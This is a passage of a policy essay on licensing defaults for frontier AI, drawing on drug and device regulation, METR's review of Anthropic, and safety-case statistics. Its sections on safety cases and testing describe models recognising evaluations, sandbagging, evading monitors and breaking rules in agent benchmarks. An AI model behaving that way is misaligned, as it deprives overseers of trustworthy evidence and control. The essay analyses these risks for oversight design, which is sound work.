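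The evidence did not settle whether progress had doubled. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of model capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges include 2, so whether progress is treated as having doubled depends on whether Anthropic has to show that it is below that threshold or someone else has to show that it is above.

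On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with two earlier versions. Eight days earlier, the company had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It had also admitted that it once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward.

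That admission is a good reason to act on forecasts. Benchmarks can measure faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the results will always decide late. Counting expected progress is therefore a cautious way to handle uncertainty, much like the 2025 decision on Opus 4.

The consequences are much milder than before, though. The 2024 policy included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, tests of its models' behavior, and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble. Anthropic does not have to pause unless one of the two promises about competitors applies, and it said it was still "evaluating the implications". A company can more easily declare a threshold met early if doing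 so does not delay its products.

### From claim to evidence

For future models, Anthropic's recommendations now call for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, rather than a list of required safeguards. This resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to nuclear energy and other industries where accidents can be disastrous.

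A safety case starts with a claim that evidence could support or refute. "The model is safe" is too vague. A company that wants its model to write software for internal use might instead claim that, on any given task, the chance of the model successfully sabotaging the company's systems is below one in a million.

The developer next makes an argument that breaks the claim into steps. OpenAI's framework lists several arguments a developer could use. The model might consistently avoid harmful actions, people and other AI systems might catch any it attempts, or restricted permissions might leave it unable to do damage. The developer then has to supply evidence for each step, and much of that evidence consists of tests in which nothing went wrong.

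### How much a clean record proves

If a model fails on a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With a 1% failure rate, it would pass 100 tests 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests prove rather little. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

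Under the rule of three, a developer that runs n independent tests without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% level is a convention, like the usual threshold for drug trials. With 300 clean tests, the developer can conclude that the rate is below 1%, and with 3,000, that it is below 0.1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and if one of them fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million.

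A safety case can reduce the number of tests by relying on several safeguards. With invented results, the company's argument about sabotage might look like this:

| Step | Evidence | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| Model rarely attempts sabotage | No attempts in 3,000 test tasks | 1 in 1,000 |
| Monitor catches attempts | It catches all 300 that researchers plant | 1 in 100 |
| Permissions block whatever the monitor misses | They block all 30 simulated attacks | 1 in 10 |

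Multiplying the three limits gives one in a million from 3,330 tests instead of three million. (Confidence in the combined figure is somewhat lower, at least 86%, because any of the three limits could be wrong.)

The multiplication assumes that the failure of one safeguard does not make the others more likely to fail, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument. A model that can recognize a test might behave well in all 3,000 tasks and use the same skill to avoid the monitor. In the worst case, the safeguards in the first two rows then provide no protection, and the evidence supports a limit of only one in ten. A reviewer should spend more time on this possibility than on checking the 3,330 results.

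METR found a different weakness in Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, which relied partly on a survey of how the company's staff used the models. METR (2026) thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people answer such questions unreliably. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before it could do all the research itself. Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it expected such a speed-up.

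### When tests do not resemble real use

The rule of three holds only if the tests are independent and resemble the tasks the model will face after release. Asking each of 30 questions in 100 wordings produces 3,000 results, but if the model handles every wording of a question alike, they count as only 30 independent tests. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 10% instead of 0.1%.

A low failure rate on typical requests is weak evidence that safeguards will hold against attackers, who keep looking for a request that works and then repeat or share it. Despite extensive testing before Fable's launch, Amazon's researchers soon found a way around some of its safeguards.

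A test also fails to resemble real use if the model detects it and behaves differently. Late in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Help Net Security wrote in November that the released model did this more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thought this made its real-world behavior harder to predict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the same month, also reported more signs of evaluation awareness.

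The 96% figure could weaken the evidence considerably. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of 3,000 tasks and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 120 tasks then show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If it behaves well in all 120, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.5% on its rate of misbehavior in such situations, 25 times the 0.1% limit that the full set seemed to support. Showing that this rate is below one in a million would take 75 million tests, because only 4% of them would count.

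This calculation is pessimistic, because a model that suspects a test may behave exactly as it would otherwise. It may also suspect tests during ordinary work, in which case the test runs where it suspects a test do resemble real use. A developer can compare the model's behavior on tasks where it mentions suspecting a test with its behavior on tasks where it doesn't, but there may be few tasks without such a mention, and a model can be suspicious without showing it.

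Rule-out tests are especially vulnerable. If a model scores poorly on a test of weapons knowledge, it may lack the knowledge, it may be holding back (known as sandbagging), or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, its framework calls for a testing method that overcomes it or a deliberately high estimate of the model's true ability. Anthropic won't guarantee that it can keep meeting its own recommendations on sabotage, since AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing".

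### What METR could see

An outside reviewer can examine evidence that a developer will not publish. In 2026 METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny, they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

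METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes forecasts for future models, according to Zinner, so the public cannot check the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its November announcement. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason to withhold it if fast progress is itself the danger, but withholding it also protects the company's commercial secrets.

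METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It could also compare what the company said in public and in private. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

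METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking the models had not. Readers who cannot see the evidence still learn something from the review, because METR was willing to contradict the company that gave it access.

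METR also had to take some things on trust. The February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the staff survey, and Anthropic shared only some of this evidence with METR. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, but even an unredacted report contains only what the company chose to include. METR can point out that evidence is missing, but it cannot block a model's release until the company supplies it, as the FDA can with a drug.

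METR published its review of the August report on November 5, almost four months after the date the report covered. The review could influence later decisions but not the release of the models it assessed. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire under the September 2026 accord could also finish their work too late to affect a release.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review in one situation. If a risk report covers models that cross the threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see every section with only legally required redactions. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who must have no financial interest in the company, and an independent trust that helps oversee the company must approve the choice. It is unclear whether the November announcement triggers this rule. The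 announcement concerned future models and the overall pace of progress, and a day earlier Anthropic had written that it did not think Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had met the threshold.

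## How defaults weaken and what strengthens them

Most of the licensing systems described in earlier sections still make the applicant prove its case, but many have loosened because officials changed the test, the deadline or the decision-maker. Commercial pressure is part of the reason. Patients, farmers and presidents have also wanted faster approvals, and some of the old rules were too strict.

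### The cases side by side

| System | If the regulator is silent | Who has to persuade | Standard | Clock | Main route of loosening | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs (US) | Not sold | Company | "Substantial evidence" | 6 or 10 months | Deadlines, surrogate endpoints, one trial | Later safety problems in 15% of near-deadline drugs, 5% of others; cause disputed |
| New supplement ingredients (US) | Sold | FDA | Significant or unreasonable risk | 75 days | Exemption from additive rules | From 4,000 products to at least 50,000 |
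| Food packaging (US) | Sold | Company, if FDA finishes in time | "Reasonable certainty" of no harm | 120 days | Switch to notification | Companies withdrew 212 of 924 notices |
| Most medical devices (US) | Not sold | Company | Similar to an earlier device | 90-day target | Chains of small changes | One hip failed at over four times the usual rate |
| Reactors (US) | Not built | Company | "Adequate protection" | 18 months | Deadlines, new decision-makers | Faster reviews; effect on safety unknown |
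| Pesticides (US) | Not sold | Company | No "unreasonable adverse effects" | Varies | Conditional approval, exemptions | Dicamba damaged about 3.6 million acres in one season |
| New industrial chemicals (US) | Not made | Company, in effect | Unreasonable risk "not likely" | 90 days | Judging only planned uses | Most reviews late; effect on risk unknown |
| H200 chips for China | Not shipped | Nobody in particular | None | 90 days | Weaker presumption, tariff | 879,868 chips approved, including some other models |
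| US review of AI models | Released | Nobody, by law | None published | 30 days | Draft's 90 days cut to 30 | None |
| California and New York AI laws | Released | Nobody, before release | Developer's own plan | None | Legislators dropped stricter tests | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Released | Commission | Recall "necessary and appropriate" | None before release | Late reports allowed | No recall by early December 2026 |
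| Chinese chatbots | Offline | Company | Numerical pass marks | None in practice | Exemptions for research and internal use | Over 700 services listed |

Only the drug and device entries compare harm between groups of products. The dicamba figure is an estimate of damage without a comparison, and the others are counts of decisions, delays or products. Agencies that loosen a rule seldom arrange to study the effects.

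### Ways around a default

Seven routes recur in these cases, apart from clearance by similarity:

- Deadlines and fees make a slow review costly for the agency, as at FDA and the NRC, even where silence still means refusal.
- Conditional approval puts a product on sale before the evidence is complete, as with aducanumab and the insecticide clothianidin.
- Exemptions let a product skip the ordinary test, as sulfoxaflor did under repeated emergency permits.
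- A changed test can turn a failure into a success on the same evidence, as when FDA judged aducanumab by its effect on amyloid.
- A different decision-maker may apply the same words less strictly. An NRC executive now holds hearings that the commissioners used to hold.
- Payment or a political override gives officials a reason to approve that has nothing to do with safety, like the government's share of Nvidia's revenue from China.
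- Customers come to depend on a product already released, as farmers did after planting dicamba-resistant seed.

These routes reinforce each other. Conditional approval gets a product to customers, and once they depend on it, the condition is hard to enforce. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research. For drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, more than seven in ten commitments were late by the end of 2020.

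Regulators can also drop a requirement without formally repealing it. According to 24x7 Magazine, FDA announced in June 2026 that it intended to exempt some low-risk medical devices from the requirement to file a notice before sale, and that it would not enforce the requirement in the meantime. This is probably harmless for those devices. Device makers also influence the pace of the remaining reviews by negotiating with FDA over its fees and performance goals. *MDUFA VI* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the two sides had agreed by July on commitments for the next five years.

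### How a device inherits its clearance

Congress began requiring federal review of medical devices in 1976 and sorted them into three classes. Toothbrushes are in the lowest class, infusion pumps in the middle one and the riskiest implants in the highest. A high-risk device was supposed to need premarket approval, which requires the company to show with clinical data that the device is safe and effective. Most other devices that FDA reviews go through a process called 510(k).

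Under 510(k), a company names an earlier device, called a predicate, and argues that its device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions. Once FDA clears the device, another company can use it as a predicate.

The applicant therefore keeps the burden of persuasion, but it only has to show that its device is equivalent to an earlier one. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), which FDA commissioned, points out that nobody had systematically assessed the individual devices on sale before 1976, where every chain of predicates begins. It also found that equivalence is easy to show. About 15% of the submissions that FDA decided in fiscal years 2005–2007 involved new technology,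 and FDA found 99.5% of those equivalent.

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how small differences accumulate over a chain of clearances. It traces a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, through 50 devices in 15 product categories. The robot's ancestors include a gauze dissector and a positioning device that FDA classed with operating tables. A company can also cite several predicates and take a different feature from each, so every part may have a precedent even though nobody has tested the combination in patients.

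Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of patients with an early implant need another operation within five years, and that each new version fails a tenth more often than the last. To have an 80% chance of detecting the second version's increase to 3.3% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group. After 15 such increases, the failure rate is 3% × 1.1<sup>15</sup>, or about 12.5%, and a trial against the original implant would need only about 120 patients in each group. Trials that compare each device only with its predecessor can therefore miss a decline that a comparison with the original would detect.

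### Metal-on-metal hips

In a metal-on-metal artificial hip, the ball and socket are both metal, and friction between them can release particles into the surrounding tissue. FDA put these hips in the highest-risk class, but Congress had let such devices use the 510(k) process temporarily, until FDA wrote rules requiring full approval. In 1990, Congress told FDA to set a schedule for finishing those rules. At the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still use the 510(k) process.

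Between 1976 and 1995, FDA cleared 701 hip devices based on their similarity to existing devices and approved only 34 through the full process, according to *Improving the Postmarket Surveillance of Total Joint Arthroplasty Devices*. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cites GAO figures showing that FDA cleared 228 of 342 high-risk submissions on the same basis from 2003 to 2007.

One of the hips was the ASR XL, made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades. FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing it unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year replacement rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate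 for all artificial hips, and DePuy recalled the device worldwide. By then about 93,000 people had received the ASR XL or a related ASR implant that resurfaces the hip joint, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

The resurfacing implant allows a rough comparison of the two routes. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* reports that both versions entered the European market by claiming equivalence, but that the FDA did not approve the resurfacing version. The full process thus kept that version off the American market, while the other, closely related version entered on the basis of similarity.

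A clinical trial might have caught the problem. Ardaugh and colleagues, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, noted that the Australian data showed a higher replacement rate after only nine months. Laboratory tests missed it. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that failed hips showed more wear than the tests submitted for clearance had predicted. In May 2016 FDA ended the temporary exception, which had lasted 40 years, and began requiring full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. None is approved for sale.

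The hip is a clear case of a flawed device being cleared, but one case doesn't show that clearance by similarity is dangerous in general. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices based on a predicate with a recall of the most serious kind had 6.4 times the risk of such a recall, compared with matched devices. Inherited defects could explain this, but so could risks shared by certain types of device, if the matching didn't account for them. MedTech Dive reports a separate study in which devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled, as one would expect if years of use are evidence of safety.

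Recall counts are also misleading. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), but that fully approved devices were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices. Approved devices are inherently riskier, so their higher recall rate does not justify less testing. The Institute of Medicine saw no public-health crisis but still recommended replacing the 510(k) process, because equivalence to an unassessed device cannot establish safety. FDA has kept the process, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists advice on choosing predicates among the documents to be finished.

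### Successive versions of an AI model

American regulators already clear most medical AI for market because it is similar to existing devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices, of which 60 had been recalled. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

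A general-purpose model could pass in much the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind rule under which the company assesses a frontier model's first release, but later versions only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Whether a later version is assessed therefore depends on the baseline. If the company compared each version with the last and ignored gains below 10%, twelve successive 5% gains would never trigger an assessment, although together they would raise performance by about 80%.

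Similar performance does not guarantee similar safety. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested old and new models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios that measure whether AI agents break rules to reach a goal. Five of the newer models misbehaved less than their predecessors, and four misbehaved more.

Customers may not know that they have a new version. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that the name "deepseek-chat" had referred to a series of different systems over 19 months. Six of the nine companies in the study released safety comparisons between versions, but a customer needs to know which version those results describe.

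The EU's code of practice has a formal similarity rule. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the model scores no higher on simple capability benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company foresees no materially different danger. It can then skip independent evaluation. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models at once and demonstrates the safety of the most capable.

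The code mostly prevents long chains, because a reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The second option resembles the treatment of devices sold before 1976, although the company must also know the older model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If a reference model loses that status, the company has six months to find another or complete the full assessment. American device makers, by contrast, can often use a recalled device as a predicate.

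A new frontier model will usually be too capable to qualify under the European rule, so similarity matters more for the updates that follow. The time testing takes is a weaker reason to skip it for AI models than for hip implants, because a developer can rerun most tests on an updated model within weeks, while a surgeon has to wait years to learn how long an implant lasts.

### Silence that looks like approval

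When an approval system fails, it is usually because officials say yes too easily. A notification system can fail before officials form any view, because they lack the evidence they would need to object. EPA often lacked that evidence under the 1976 chemicals law. The public then sees a product that has completed a government process.

The more likely an agency is to object to a dangerous product, the more reassuring its silence is. In the earlier example of 1,000 new chemicals, the chance that a chemical was dangerous was 5% before EPA's review and 2.3% if EPA did not object. If EPA had not reviewed the chemicals at all, the chance would have stayed at 5%.

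FDA's regulations forbid companies to present 510(k) clearance as official approval, but the agency has itself added to the confusion between the two. The Institute of Medicine noted that FDA described the 510(k) process as a way to ensure devices are safe and effective, a purpose Congress had not given the process. The same confusion arose over Anthropic's Fable 5, when a person close to the company said the government had approved a release that needed no approval.

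### Disasters and other reasons to tighten

Defaults usually move towards refusal after people get hurt. The sulfanilamide deaths led to the 1938 drug law, thalidomide led to the 1962 amendments, and Three Mile Island led to new requirements for reactors. Scientific advances also mattered. Carpenter argues that the crises of the 1930s combined with advances in pathology and pharmacology, and that FDA had developed much of its modern system for judging effectiveness before thalidomide. Congress could require tests in both drug laws because scientists already knew roughly how to perform them. The Commerce Department had no such test in June 2026, which helps explain why it imposed controls on Anthropic without a published standard.

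Disasters also make some victims more visible than others. A poison that kills a hundred people within weeks is easy to trace, but it is hard to trace a few extra heart attacks among thousands of users to a supplement. Deaths caused by delays in approving a product are even less visible. A regulator that learns only from disasters will therefore be too lax about slow harms and too strict about products whose absence causes harm that is hard to notice.

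Sometimes a default tightens without a disaster. Courts made it harder to keep DDT and chlorpyrifos in use, and the chemical industry accepted a stricter federal law in 2016 partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Competition between countries doesn't always weaken standards. European drug regulators long demanded less evidence than the FDA, but according to Carpenter they moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider them stricter.

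### Capture, reputation and sympathetic allies

The economist George Stigler gave the classic commercial explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). An industry has much at stake in its regulation, while each member of the public has little, so the industry organizes and politicians respond to it. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now called regulatory capture.

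Stigler was at least as interested in rules that keep competitors out as in lax approval, which people often cite regulatory capture to explain. Established companies may want strict licensing if they already have a license. The advantage that old pesticides had over new competitors fits his theory better than a general loosening of standards would.

Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) instead attributes the FDA's caution to concern for its reputation among doctors, scientists, Congress, companies and patients. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation badly and publicly, while delay usually does it little harm. The same concern explains some of the agency's haste, because AIDS activists drew attention to delays and statutory deadlines made late decisions easy to count. Companies also have a reason to cooperate, since most will need the FDA's goodwill for their next drug.

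Reputation restrains an agency only when outsiders can see what it does. Export licensing and the White House's framework for AI models are largely secret, so Carpenter's theory gives less reason to expect caution or consistency from these reviews than from the FDA's.

Commercial pressure is not the only cause, since the richest industries have not won the weakest defaults. The drug industry has won deadlines and shorter trials, but it has never recovered the automatic approval it lost in 1962. China's regulator made companies wait for a review that the written rules barely mention. National security has strengthened some defaults and weakened others, since it was a reason to restrict Anthropic's models and also a reason to sell large drones to countries that might otherwise buy Chinese ones.

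Companies are most likely to get a rule loosened when a more sympathetic group wants the same thing. Patients' families supported aducanumab, cotton farmers supported dicamba, and supplement users supported the 1994 supplement law. These allies often had a good case, so a company's profiting from a looser rule is poor evidence against it.

### Loosenings that were corrections

Loosening a rule corrects a mistake if the rule kept out products that were probably worth having, or required evidence that would not have changed the decision. Accelerated approval meets this standard for HIV drugs, because their surrogate endpoints proved reliable. Shorter advisory reviews for reactors that repeat a familiar design also meet it. The switch to notification for food packaging probably does too, since FDA kept the power to object.

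Approving aducanumab was unjustified because FDA lowered its standard of evidence without learning whether the drug helped anyone. The supplement law is unjustified for risky stimulants like ephedra, though it may be reasonable for ordinary vitamins. Sulfoxaflor's emergency permits could be defended for a season or two, but not year after year in place of bee studies. The temporary exception for hip implants was reasonable in 1976 but became a mistake when it was neglected and left in place.

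Several recent changes are harder to judge. Allowing H200 chip sales to China was a correction only if Chinese buyers could soon have got comparable computing power elsewhere. Anthropic's decision to stop promising unilateral delays depends on a similar claim about its rivals. In both cases, people who wanted the looser rule hold much of the evidence.

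## Choices in designing a license for frontier models

A license that presumes denial keeps a model off the market until its developer persuades the regulator to approve it. Supporters argue that the possible harm is large, that developers hold evidence that no one else has, and that published weights cannot be recalled. Opponents object to the delay and to the power that such a license gives officials. These arguments are stronger for some kinds of release than for others, so a single default for every model is hard to defend.

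### The case for presuming denial

If a model might help someone start an epidemic, the possible harm far exceeds the benefit of releasing it a few months sooner. That makes the error-cost threshold very low, and ambiguous test results cannot show that the risk is below it.

A presumption of denial also gives developers, who know their models best, a reason to find out whether those models are safe. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) analyzes a company that earns the same profit whether or not its product is harmful. Without regulation, the company releases the product at once and never withdraws it. AI developers do test their models and sometimes hold them back, because they care about lawsuits, their reputations and often safety. But a developer that doesn't have to convince a regulator can stop testing whenever a rival gets close.

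The two possible mistakes also differ in how long their effects last. If a regulator wrongly holds a model back for three months, the public loses three months of its benefits, but if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the harm can continue for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

### The case against

Delaying a model's release can make people less safe. OpenAI warned that keeping models like GPT-5.6 from defenders leaves critical infrastructure more exposed, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also argues for spreading defensive AI tools widely and adds that companies providing access to a model are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. These are good reasons to release a model quickly if it runs on the developer's computers, but they do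 little to support publishing weights, because the developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy.

A frontier model has no fixed use, so its developer cannot list everything it would have to prove. A strict presumption of denial could therefore become a ban in practice.

Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. If a license cost as much as NuScale paid to certify one reactor design, most startups could not enter the market. Exempting small developers would help, as long as none of them builds something dangerous.

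Officials can abuse the power to license. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. A presumption of denial makes abuse easier because officials can leave an application unanswered, without refusing it or giving a reason, and so pressure the company to please them.

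A license binds only the developers that a government can reach. Truth on the Market considers a scenario in which open models can nearly catch up to the frontier within a few quarters. Licensing the leading American models would then delay a dangerous ability by less than a year. That delay helps if defenders use it to repair vulnerable software, but it helps much less against a threat with no quick remedy, such as a new pathogen.

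### Where drug-style approval fits badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as mandatory testing tied to a regulator's veto. This gives drug companies an incentive to test carefully and keep the regulator's goodwill. It would probably do the same for AI developers, since the leading ones release new models several times a year.

Other conditions that make drug approval work are weaker or missing in AI. A molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and customers can alter a model by training it further or connecting it to new tools, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. Drug regulators also know most of the dangers to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. AI testers mostly look for harms that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing to the stress tests that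 regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Oversight is another weakness. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, while the EU's AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety in June 2026. Drug regulators usually know when a trial is taking place, but an AI developer can run a test without telling anyone. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need huge data centers, whose owners could report the runs. This check would weaken if training became much cheaper.

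Carpenter and Ezell, who neither rule out approval nor conclude that it is the best system, suggest that governments first learn from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, as American drug regulators did over most of a century. They acknowledge that the first disaster under this approach might be too severe to recover from. Lighter rules are useful preparation only if they provide the evidence a licensing agency would need. Officials learn much less under a law that has developers publish a safety plan than under one that lets officials inspect the tests.

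### Licensing the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies instead of individual models or their uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

One objection to regulating models is that training compute is an increasingly poor guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Regulators could instead cover any model with a dangerous ability, but developers would then have a reason not to test their models for dangerous abilities.

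Regulating how models are used has different problems. A user cannot fix a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and the rules can be absurdly broad. Under a Texas bill considered in early 2025, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that determined who saw the ad.

Rules for the whole company can also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as poor protection of research secrets or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan see two main objections. A developer might split itself into smaller companies to stay below the spending limit, but courts already know how to treat such companies as one. Dangerous abilities could also spread to companies that spend far less, a harder problem for which Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer.

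Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is a convincing way to decide whom to regulate. The July FRONTIER Act similarly set revenue and spending thresholds for its outside assessments. The proposal doesn't settle the default, though, because a regulator that licenses a company still has to decide which of the company's actions need permission. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that open, and say their approach could support anything from disclosure rules to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

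### When an applicant stops testing

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is safe. Everyone sees each result and updates the probability that the product is safe. The applicant stops researching when this probability rises to S, the level needed for approval, or falls to s, the level at which further research is no longer worth its cost.

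The chance of approval follows from a simple rule. Evidence can move a probability up or down, but the average of the possible final probabilities must equal the starting one, q. If A is the chance of approval, then

A × S + (1 − A) × s = q, which gives A = (q − s) / (S − s).

Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of being safe and the regulator requires 99%. The points at which the developer gives up are invented:

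| Developer gives up when chance of safety falls to | Chance of approval | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (testing is free) | 51% | 100% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 38% | 75% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 17% | 34% | 0.3% |

The standard is the same in every row, but in the last row expensive testing makes the developer abandon two-thirds of its safe models. A regulator that counts only the dangerous models it approves would consider that row the best.

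The regulator's powers affect when the developer stops testing. If the developer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it tests only until the regulator would barely prefer approval to refusal. If the regulator can always ask for more evidence, it sets a higher bar because the developer pays for the tests, and the developer gives up sooner on doubtful products. A regulator that commits to a standard in advance will choose a more lenient one to keep the developer testing. Both sides are then better off than when the regulator can keep asking for more, which is a strong reason to publish the standard in advance.

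Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, giving the applicant more control can produce the best overall result. But they count the applicant's profit as part of the social benefit, and that profit probably matters little if a mistake could kill thousands of people. They also assume that the applicant cannot hide results. A developer that could hide them would run many tests and submit only the good results, so a license should require a complete record of the developer's tests.

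Liability, the duty to pay for harm after it happens, also affects the decision. Henry and colleagues find that if a company receives the full benefit of its product, making it pay for all the harm gives it the right incentives. If much of the benefit goes to other people, full liability makes the company do too little research and withdraw the product too early. In that case, Henry and colleagues would rely more on approval with a lenient standard, as with vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

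Lawsuits against AI developers are already common. Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker listing nearly 100, including one by a pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung. Courts can handle such cases because the victim and the damage are identifiable. Liability is a much weaker deterrent against catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Even Anthropic, at its May 2026 valuation, could not have paid for the trillion-dollar catastrophe in the earlier FRONTIER Act example.

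### If releasing a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. A prior restraint is a government order or license requirement that stops speech before it happens, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. If releasing a model counts as speech, the Constitution may prevent American legislators from putting the burden of persuasion on the developer.

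The leading case on licensing began in 1962, when Ronald Freedman, who owned a theater in Baltimore, refused to submit a harmless French film to Maryland's censors. MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland* notes that the case took two years to reach the Supreme Court. In 1965 the Court ruled that a censor bears the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect a film. The encyclopedia entry *Freedman v. Maryland 380 U.S. 51 (1965)* explains that a state may require advance screening, but the censor must quickly either license the film or go to court. The court must also decide promptly.

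If these rules applied to AI, the government could demand test results before release, so the developer could still bear the burden of production. The government would bear the burden of persuasion, and its silence could not count as refusal for long. An approval rule like the MONITOR Act's would therefore need a short deadline followed by a court case.

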